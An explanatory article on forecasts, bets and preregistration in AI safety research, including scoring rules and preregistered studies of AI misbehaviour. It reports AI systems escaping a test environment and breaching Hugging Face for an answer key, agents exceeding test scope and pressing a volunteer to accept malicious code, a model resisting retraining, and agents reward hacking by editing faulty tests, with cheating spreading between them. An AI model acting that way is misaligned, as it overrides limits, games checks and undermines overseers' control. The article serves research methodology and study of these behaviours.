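# Timestamped forecasts, public bets and preregistration in AI safety research

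## What makes a prediction checkable

Research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, largely makes claims about the future. Some researchers expect advanced systems to pursue aims their developers did not intend, which they call misalignment. Others expect ordinary engineering to keep the problem small. New experiments and incidents appear every few months, and each camp tends to read them as support for its own view. To judge which theory is doing better, an outsider needs to know what each one implied before the results came in. Researchers can record this in advance through forecasts with verifiable dates, public bets and preregistration (recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data).

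Some of the pressure to keep records of predictions comes from critics. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks public arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument: the claim that AI will destroy humanity is speculation rather than science because it lacks testable hypotheses or predictive models. A good record of predictions would directly answer that charge.

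Without a checkable prediction, people with different views can each claim that the same event supports theirs, as happened after an incident in July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, working with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of the environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answer key. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worried about AI for years, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". The writer Tomas Pueyo, in Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, called it "exactly what doomers predicted". Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) took a calmer view, arguing that society should expect and even welcome such incidents because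 complex technologies produce accidents however well people manage them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the breach proved what the company had "long believed", that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety.

A theory *predicts* a result if it implied the result before anyone knew it, and *accommodates* the result if its supporters fitted the theory to it afterwards. Both sides cite work that predates the incident. Alexander cites AI 2027, a 2025 scenario he helped write, which argued that training AI systems to complete tasks would give them goals based on task success. The think tank's essay cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about "normal accidents" in 1984. Neither commentator quotes a probability for an event like this one, so it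 is hard to tell how much of their expectation is prediction rather than accommodation.

Whether a prediction came before or after the result can matter because it is evidence about how someone arrived at a theory. Suppose one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the irregular string of heads and tails, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both theories are the same and fit the same tosses, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) credits the case to the philosopher Patrick Maher. Luck alone would produce 99 correct predictions about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person very probably has a method that works, whereas reciting known tosses takes no method. Maher saw the same pattern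 in the history of chemistry. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) notes that Mendeleev's 1871 table had 62 elements when Mendeleev predicted another, eka-silicon. Chemists took that prediction far more seriously once they had found gallium and scandium, which Mendeleev had also predicted. Two more elements added very little data to the existing 62, so Maher concluded that the successful predictions had impressed the chemists. A simpler reason for caution is that people who fit a theory to a known result often patch it awkwardly and judge their own patches too kindly.

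Sometimes it makes no difference whether the hypothesis or the data came first. A teacher who averages a class's test scores and announces the mean has built the hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data could hardly support it better. Similarly, if 99 coin tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, someone who only watched them is about as credible on toss 100 as someone who predicted them all, because anyone can see the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these examples from Deborah Mayo and Marc Lange. John Maynard Keynes went further and called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has other grounds behind it, and that those grounds make it credible. Outsiders can check the grounds directly in easy cases such as an average, which leaves no freedom in how it is computed. But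 theories about how AI systems will behave leave a great deal of freedom, and outsiders cannot see how much of it a theorist has used, so it is worth recording when a prediction was made.

### Five parts of a usable record

Here are two versions of one claim, both invented for illustration. The vague one:

> AI agents will sooner or later escape their test environments and attack someone.

And a precise one, lodged with a public forecasting site in December 2026:

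> During 2027, at least one AI developer or government testing body will state in writing that an AI system it was testing gained access to an outside organisation's computers without that organisation's permission. Cases count even if the testers had switched off the system's safeguards. The forecaster puts the probability of such a statement at 70%. A named security researcher, acceptable to both sides, will rule by 31 January 2028, and the forecaster will publish the ruling either way.

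A checkable prediction has a deadline, and others can verify when it was made. If it says only that something will happen "sooner or later", no amount of waiting can show it to be wrong. A post on a website that its author can edit is weak evidence of when the prediction was made, so a copy held by a registry, a forecasting site or a web archive is much better.

A date alone is not enough to make a prediction checkable. In late 2024 researchers reported that Anthropic's model Claude had resisted attempts to retrain it, and critics complained that safety researchers would have raised the alarm whatever happened. Either result could be alarming, because a model that resists retraining can fight its makers and a model that gives in is easy to turn to bad ends. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* Alexander says he answered one such critic by linking to a 2015 wiki entry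 on corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to let people change its values, to show that the worry about resistance was almost a decade old. He called the reply "more of a point-winning exercise" than something that would convince anyone. The entry shows that researchers did not invent the worry after seeing the result, but not what they would have concluded from a compliant model. It also had no probability or judge attached, and no opponent had agreed beforehand on what would count as resistance.

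Opponents also have to agree on what the outcome is, and they can easily disagree about what counts as an "escape" or an "attack". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, the institute found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test's intended scope. One agent created fake online identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer rejected the code, and the agents had not broken out of anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. Someone defending the vague claim could count this as a correct prediction, and an opponent could just as reasonably refuse. Under the precise claim, the episode with the volunteer does not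 count, because the agent gained no access.

Words about motive also make a forecast hard to check. After the Hugging Face breach, the journalist Casey Newton collected dismissive replies from his readers in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One reader insisted that the only intent involved came from the prompt. That reader and Newton might never agree on whether an AI had "tried to" break in or had "gone rogue", so they might never settle a forecast worded that way. The precise claim covers only whether the system got in and whether it had permission.

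The third item is a probability. In ordinary speech, "will" and "we should expect" can each mean anything from 55% to 99%. Alexander wrote that the Hugging Face breach was in some sense not surprising, and the AI Security Institute wrote that its own incident was more severe than it had anticipated. Each remark implies a probability that nobody can now recover.

Even careful wording leaves borderline cases, such as a break-in at a contractor that works for the developer, so the record needs a judge whom both sides name in advance. Another of Newton's readers dismissed the July breach as "basically a marketing pitch" for OpenAI's models. A forecaster who agreed with that reader could put off conceding indefinitely if the decision were his.

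The last requirement, publication regardless of the result, protects against selective reporting. Someone who makes twenty independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they publish only a success, they can appear to have foresight. The same problem can affect scientific studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from 1959 in which researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices in a study that someone can vary until they get the result they want.

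### Putting numbers on who was right

When two people have given probabilities for the same event, anyone can calculate how strongly the outcome favours one of them. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose A gives an event 80% and B gives it 20%. If it happens, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in A's favour. If it does not happen, the ratio is 4 in B's favour, because B gave that result 80% and A gave it 20%.

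An observer multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio. If she trusted A and B equally before, she should now favour A by 4 to 1. If she trusted B ten times as much as A, she should still favour B, but by 10 to 4. The ratio is often easier to use as a base-2 logarithm, which is measured in *bits*. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and bits from independent events add up.

If the worried and calm sides would both have given an event like the Hugging Face breach a 90% probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the breach provides zero bits of evidence for either side, however vivid it was. If the calm side had given it only 30%, the ratio would be 3, or about 1.6 bits in favour of the worried side. Alexander describes objectors who held that language models merely imitate people and have no goals. A low probability from them would have made the breach count as evidence, but he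 doesn't quote one.

Two other measures can be used to score a forecaster without a rival. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event happens, A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. In the form where lower is better, it is −log₂ of that probability, so A scores 0.32 bits and B scores 2.32, a difference of exactly two bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

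The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme confidence differently. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 99.99% gets 0.9998, which is barely worse. Their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecaster who claimed certainty and was wrong has an infinite logarithmic score, which no later forecasts can offset. Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

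Two bits is weak evidence. Even if B's 20% was exactly right, the event still happens one time in five, and an observer would then shift towards A, the wrong person. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 6.6 bits. If A's forecasts are accurate, each question like this yields 1.2 bits on average (two bits gained 80% of the time and two lost 20%), so five or six questions would be enough. But disagreements of 80% against 20% are unusually wide. With A at 60% and B at 40%, the average gain drops to about 0.12 bits, and reaching 100 to 1 takes nearly 60 questions.

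Those questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI often are not. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both the Hugging Face breach and the British tests, and the testers had turned off safeguards in both cases. Counting the two incidents as separate wins for the same forecaster would overstate her lead.

A forecaster's success also does not necessarily support her theory. A's 80% on the precise claim above would combine her view of AI systems with guesses about how carefully companies isolate their tests and how readily they disclose problems, so she could win because she understands corporate disclosure.

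The parties to a dispute may also agree about the event being forecast. Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying of the recent incidents, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She attributes the behaviour to an old problem, in which systems find shortcuts that meet a stated goal but defeat its purpose, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants people to take the same incidents "extremely seriously", because the behaviour appears at several developers that have billions of dollars' worth of incentive to remove it. Both might give a 95% probability to another such incident next year. A forecast could test their disagreement only if they gave different probabilities, perhaps on whether the behaviour persists once testers fix their environments and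 write clearer instructions. A question whose answer would change both parties' views is called a crux, and finding one is often harder than scoring it.

### Kinds of record

People in AI safety record predictions in several ways, and few of these records have all five parts. A bet has named opponents and usually a clear outcome, as when the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a bet at even odds doesn't show whether the two sides' probabilities were 80% and 20% or 51% and 49%. A scenario can cover years of connected events without giving a probability for most of them. The consequences of being wrong also differ.

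| Kind of record | Who commits | To what | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The team running a study | Its hypotheses, methods and analysis | A failed hypothesis in public view |
| Forecast of a study's result | Experts or laypeople who have not seen the data | A number for the result | Usually slight: a poor score |
| Forecasting platform, tournament or survey | Many people, some of them anonymous | Probabilities on a shared list of questions | Rank or prize money; in a survey, often nothing |
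| Dated scenario or prediction list | One author or a small team | A series of events with dates | Reputation, if somebody grades it |
| Public bet | Two named opponents | One outcome at agreed odds | Money and a visible loss |
| Statement of what would change one's mind | A party to the dispute | The evidence that would move them | A public change of position, or a public refusal to make one |

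## How preregistration works for experiments on AI models

Preregistration comes from medicine, where unfavourable trial results often stayed unpublished. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and it now holds more than half a million entries, according to Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). The US government made registration compulsory for large trials, according to an editorial in *Neurobiology of Language*. Many journals refused to review even small trials without it.

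Psychologists adopted preregistration in the 2010s, after many well-known findings had failed to replicate. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 published studies, 97% of which had reported statistically significant results. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Only 36% of the repeats were significant, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. One likely cause was *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries different analyses until a result meets the 5% threshold and reports only that one. For example, Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University had announced that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something significant appeared (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking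 by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). Journals retracted 18 of its papers.

A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its results are dull. To prevent this, the journal *Cortex* introduced Registered Reports in 2013. In this format, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and promises to publish it whatever the results. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

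### Evidence from other sciences

Registered Reports report support for their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, is a useful check on preregistration because most scientists think such powers don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of honest tests should come out significant. Wiseman and colleagues' *Registered reports* (2019) covers an early experiment with the format in parapsychology, in which 8.4% of the tests in registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. Wiseman and Watt's *Study preregistration* (2026) found corresponding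 figures of 16% and 46.6% for a later registry that did not guarantee publication.

The evidence for ordinary preregistration in psychology is weaker. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The proportion of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537, but the researchers concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. Much of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found may therefore come from the journals' promise to publish, or from researchers choosing the format for hypotheses they already doubted.

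Preregistration may do so little because researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson of the University of South Florida did a similar check of brain-wave research. Of 385 registered studies, 92 had led to published papers, and 15 of those followed their plans in full. Clayson blames hurried reporting rather than fraud, and some of the departures are trivial. But readers can't tell which ones matter unless they compare the plan with the paper.

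### What changes when the subject is a language model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model lies more often after reading that its developers plan to replace it. She writes 1,000 prompts that mention a replacement and 1,000 that do not. A second model classifies each reply as honest or deceptive, and she compares the rates of deception in the two groups. The study requires a series of choices, each with several defensible options.

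A researcher preregistering an experiment first has to pick a model, because dozens are available and she could otherwise test five and report only the one that lies. She should also specify the exact version, because a company may change how a model behaves without changing its name.

The researcher then words the prompt, and small differences in format can change the answer. Thomas and colleagues gave models 100 peer reviews and asked which ones an AI had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the right answer was none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none in all eight setups where it read the reviews one at a time, but it flagged between 11% and 13% when it read them in batches of ten.

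Sampling settings control how the model picks each word. The main one, *temperature*, sets how random the choice is. In the same experiment, Grok 4.20 flagged no reviews with a plain prompt at temperature zero and 6% in a high-temperature setup. The researcher also decides how long the model may think and what to do when a reply is garbled or never arrives. If she retries only the replies that look wrong to her, she can bias the result without noticing.

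The AI judge adds a second set of choices, since it has its own version, prompt and settings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices can matter. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as detecting a writer's political stance, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where human labels showed no effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real effect, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. Honest researchers are also at risk, because even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time when a reasonable setup was picked at random. One remedy is to have people label a sample. Using 100 human labels, without the AI's labels, kept false positives to around 10%.

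Finally, models sometimes refuse to answer. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 replies in each group are deceptive, and the model refuses 400 of the prompts that mention a replacement and none of the others. If the researcher counts refusals as honest, the deception rate is 12% in both groups. If she excludes them, the same replies give a rate of 20% (120 out of 600) for prompts that mention a replacement and 12% for the others, which is a highly significant difference.

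Two models, five wordings and two rules for refusals make 20 variants of an experiment. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Variants that share prompts and replies are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Only the researcher knows how many variants she ran. If readers knew about all 20, they could ask for a stricter threshold of 0.25% per test, which would bring the overall risk back to about 5%.

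Psychologists have similar freedom to vary their experiments, but each extra variant requires participants, money and weeks of work. Vaccaro points out that an AI researcher can try another in seconds, for pennies. Ordinary AI benchmarks are also inexpensive to rerun, but their questions and scoring rules are fixed, so researchers have less to adjust. When AI systems carry out research on their own, the person in charge may not even know how many variants they tried. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which such systems frequently p-hacked without being told to.

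### Vaccaro's simulation and template

Vaccaro, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a simulation to see how far such choices can move a result. She chose *anchoring*, a well-replicated human bias in which people who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates of something unrelated. She combined nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads first), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

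An anchoring index is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if it pulls the estimate towards itself, and negative if it pushes the estimate away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick three models from different companies that all happened to show a human-like bias and present them as a robustness check.

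Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative, and some of the spread is probably real. The nine models may well respond differently to anchors, and the five questions may differ in difficulty. The spread is a problem mainly for papers that test a small subset of the possible setups and then draw a conclusion about "language models" in general.

As a remedy, she proposes a registration form for experiments on AI agents. The table lists the form's main parts, with entries that the researcher in the invented study might write.

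| Part of the form | What the researcher commits to | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, random seeds, date of access, and limits on length, time and retries | One dated version; temperature 1; one retry if the connection fails |
| Prompts | Full text, word for word, including system messages and examples | All 2,000 prompts attached |
| Pilot history | How many wordings and models she tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | "I tried 15 wordings on two models and kept the one with the largest gap" |
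| Main analysis | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule; everything else counts as exploratory | Deceptive replies as a share of all replies, tested at the 5% level |
| AI judge | Its version and prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse | One named judge; two people settle unclear cases |
| Exclusions | Rules for garbled, refused or filtered replies | Refusals count as not deceptive |
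| Robustness checks | Every variant she plans to run, with a promise to report them all | Three models and five wordings, so 15 results |
| Staged designs | If-then rules for changing course after a pilot | If under 2% of pilot replies are deceptive, use the backup scenarios |
| Sharing | Whether and where she will post raw replies, data and code | Everything in a public archive |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Signed and dated |

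The pilot history is an unusual entry and probably the most informative one. If a researcher reports that she tried 15 prompt wordings and kept the one that gave the most dramatic result, readers will expect a smaller effect in the main experiment. Trying many wordings isn't wrong, since researchers have to develop prompts somehow.

### Objections

The economist John Horton and two co-authors argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive. They wrote, in a passage that Vaccaro quotes, that if a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make the problem worse, because cost used to limit how long anyone could search for a result. She compares AI experiments with meta-analyses, which pool existing studies. Meta-analyses are also nearly free, and researchers now widely endorse registering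 them. But the comparison supports her less than she suggests, because Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, found that psychologists seldom register their meta-analyses and do it poorly when they do.

Horton's side has a better argument, which is that the experiments are cheap enough for sceptics to rerun. Machine learning researchers already tend to publish their code, and some consider that enough protection. But the code contains only the version the researcher kept. An outsider who reruns it will probably get the same number and learn nothing about the 19 versions she discarded. To learn about those, he would have to invent alternatives and pay to run them, and few reviewers have the time. Vaccaro would rather put the burden on the researcher, who already knows what she tried.

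When an AI agent does the analysis, there may be another way to account for the search through possible analyses. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) starts from the fact that a coding agent is a program, so researchers can reset it and replay it on resampled versions of the data. They can't do this with a human analyst, who remembers the first attempt.

A harder problem is that a researcher can run the experiments first, find the version that works, and then register it. Vaccaro's answer is for researchers to report their pilot history and share their raw outputs. She concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie, though a written record makes lying riskier.

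Thomas and colleagues propose a form of preregistration that depends less on researchers' honesty. The researcher develops her method on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model did not exist when she registered the method, she cannot have tuned her prompts to it. For the mid-sized and large models they followed between August 2025 and May 2026, the wait would have averaged about two weeks.

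The researchers tested the idea with 20 models and 11 setups on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. One was the peer review task, and in the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The right answer was the second day about half the time. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). The researchers also preregistered a test on the next eligible model to appear, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

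The diary result is less impressive than it looks because Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, usually over 100 diaries. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of runs, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time anyway. Only two of their diary results reached 59%, the level an ordinary significance test requires. Blocking lucky results is still worthwhile, but fresh diaries might have done so just as well as a new model.

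Waiting for the next model also works badly for some safety questions. A food diary has the same true calorie count whichever model reads it, but if one model lies when it faces replacement and its successor does not, the first result may have been a fluke, or the developer may have trained the behaviour away. Waiting can test a claim about language models in general, but a claim about one particular model has to be tested on that model with new prompts, preferably written by somebody else.

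Preregistration leaves room for surprise discoveries, which matter a great deal in AI research because models often do things nobody expected. A researcher who finds something unexpected can publish it as exploratory and then register a second experiment to confirm it. The last common worry is that strict plans would discourage such discoveries. This worry is weaker for AI models than in psychology, because the second experiment may take an afternoon, when in psychology it could take a year.

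### Proving that the plan came first

Claesen and colleagues counted a plan as accessible only if it was permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, unambiguous and held by a third party. AI researchers can timestamp a plan in several ways, which meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Researchers can file their plans with a public registry such as OSF, run by the Center for Open Science, or AsPredicted, hosted at the University of Pennsylvania. The registry records the date and locks the text. However, both registries let researchers keep an entry private for a time, so someone could file two contradictory plans and reveal only the successful one. Poor filing also causes problems. Claesen and colleagues had to drop four plans because they could not tell which document was the final version.

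To show when they made a plan, programmers often point to a *commit*, a saved version of their files in a system such as Git. A commit can hold the exact prompts and analysis code, so it is more precise than most written plans. But its date is weak evidence because it comes from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to anything. Authors can also rewrite a project's history and upload it again. The hosting site's log of when the files arrived is stronger evidence, as is a copy that a web archive or a stranger made at the time.

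A researcher who wants to keep the plan secret can publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a modern hash. If she posts the hash somewhere with a reliable date and releases the file a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan existed on that date. This is useful for safety work that might help attackers if published early. But if she loses the file or alters it slightly, she can no longer prove that the plan existed then. She can also post hashes of several rival plans and reveal only one, so readers should ask for a full list of what she posted.

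A preregistration kept in a private file proves almost nothing to anyone else, because the owner can edit both the text and the date. It can still help a researcher avoid fooling herself about what she expected. Emailing it to a critic before the experiment makes it much stronger evidence, because the critic then has a dated copy and a reason to keep it.

None of these methods proves that the researcher had not already seen the data. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* examined 376 registered medical studies in Germany and classed only 56% of them as preregistered. In medicine, outsiders can at least compare the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. An AI experiment can finish in minutes and leave no public trace, so the date on the plan is much weaker evidence that the plan came first. Waiting for a new model helps because its release date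 is public and the researcher usually doesn't control it.

### Attempts in machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning researchers have experimented with preregistration since at least 2019, when a computer vision conference held a workshop called "Should we preregister experiments in computer vision?" NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. The proposal for the first, *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that researchers win credit mainly by beating the best previous score, so they leave out their failures and other groups waste time repeating them. Reviewers at the workshops judged papers before the results existed. According to the 2021 proposal, this meant authors had to argue from theory or earlier evidence, and reviewers had to weigh the argument and the design instead of comparing numbers. *Pre-registration for Predictive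 Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed adapting the practice to studies that build predictive models, where researchers can accidentally reuse their test data. When Vaccaro presented her paper at ICML, another major conference, in 2026, she was still asking conferences to encourage or require registration, and she described the norms for reporting AI experiments as underdeveloped.

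Scher considered a registry for AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a short post written during SERI MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Researchers would submit their plans before running their experiments, ideally to a linked journal that guaranteed to publish the results whatever they were. Others could then see which ideas had already failed. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results and use them to forecast how AI systems behave.

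Scher then listed so many problems with the registry that he advised against it. Readers learn little from a failed experiment unless they trust that the team was competent, so somebody would have to review submissions, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private or dangerous to publish, and a visible gap in the registry could lead a newcomer to the dangerous work. Writing up failures is also tedious and earns little credit. Scher suggested steps that would take less effort, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

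Most of this burden comes from running a journal and reviewing what it publishes. Timestamping a plan is far less work. Any safety team can use an existing registry, as Thomas and colleagues did with AsPredicted, and can publish a hash of the plan if it is sensitive. Without a shared registry, though, nobody can count the registered experiments that never led to a paper. Clayson could count them in his survey of brain-wave research because he had a database to search, and he found 293 registered studies that had not yet led to a published paper.

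## Preregistered studies of misalignment and how their hypotheses fared

Some researchers who study AI misbehavior have preregistered their experiments without waiting for a shared registry. In a large recent example, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to find out whether AI agents pick up *reward hacking* from one another. A model is reward hacking when it passes an automated check by exploiting the check's flaws instead of doing the task.

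### Contagious cheating

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for checking its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or tailor their code to them, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

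Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and let each one read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, before there was any teammates' code to read, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

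When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record (34%) still cheated.

Cheating spread in only some settings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. These networks used two programming problems, and on the second one all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty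 test in all 84 cases. The study's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in every round it played, and 16,129 of the 20,111 ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Before each experiment, Vaid saved a written protocol to the project's own repository. The protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code. It also gave a prediction interval for each hypothesis, the range the result should fall into if the hypothesis is right. The interval allows for both uncertainty about the true rate of cheating and chance variation in the new sample. As an invented example, if 30 of 84 agents cheated in one experiment and the next repeated its conditions, a 95% interval for the next 84 agents would run from about 18 to about 42 cheating agents.

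Predicting the interval a result will fall in is much harder than predicting which group will cheat more. After the early experiments, few people would have bet against accepted cheats spreading, but predicting whether the rate would be 60% or 94% would have been harder. The article does not report how many results fell inside their intervals, so readers cannot yet grade the study's most demanding predictions.

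Readers cannot yet check the protocols. Vaid plans to release them with the published article, along with the prediction files, the results for each agent and the code. Until then, readers have only Vaid's word that the protocols predate the results, and even after the release they will need outside evidence of the dates. The article also does not say how many pilot sessions preceded each protocol, and the agent count excludes those sessions.

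Vaid's two broader predictions held. Research into how people follow group norms led Vaid to expect that agents would copy a cheat mainly because the system had accepted it, and that a warning from an honest agent would help least in that case. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. But in several experiments most agents copied even a rejected cheat, which suggests they also cheated because the record contained code that passed the test.

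The tests within each experiment are confirmatory, but Vaid discloses that the plan for pooling the experiments was made after they had finished. In the pooled analysis, which produced the article's most striking figure, the odds of cheating were 119 times higher for agents that had seen an accepted cheat. A second way of pooling gives a ratio of 63. Both ratios are very large, so the choice of method does not change the conclusion, but it nearly doubles the number that people are likely to quote.

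### Failed hypotheses and changed plans

Makoto Fukushima made a riskier prediction, and it was wrong. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), he studied when discussion leads a group of AI agents to a false belief. He first measured how much each message from another agent swayed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by asking it to judge claims in 31,824 separate queries. From those measurements he calculated that a group of 32 agents should never settle on the wrong answer if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 members' messages, however many members started out wrong. He saved this prediction in a local file with a timestamp and a hash before he ran any group.

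In 1,414 group discussions the prediction failed. The correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time when three-quarters of the agents had started out correct. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which biased agents towards one answer before they had read any messages. The equations reproduced the results once he measured this bias for each claim and included it. He came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and labels it as unregistered. The revised theory then matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions on a second model, which is better evidence because its numbers come from single agents and none are fitted to the group discussions.

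*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined whether chatbots correct their errors when a user pushes back. Both hypotheses in the pilot registration failed, and Tran reported them as failures. In two later registrations, Tran set a clearer target, predicting that unless the user supplied an answer, models would repair fewer than 15% of the errors that had already survived one repeat of the question. The observed rate stayed under 15% in every case, across 590 errors from four models.

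But one of those models supplied only 61 errors. If it had repaired five of them, or 8%, its true rate could still have been as high as 18%. Tran later ran about 300 new errors per model, and the range of uncertainty excluded 15% for every type of prompt except one. Researchers who include a threshold in their plan should state whether the estimate alone or the whole range has to meet the threshold.

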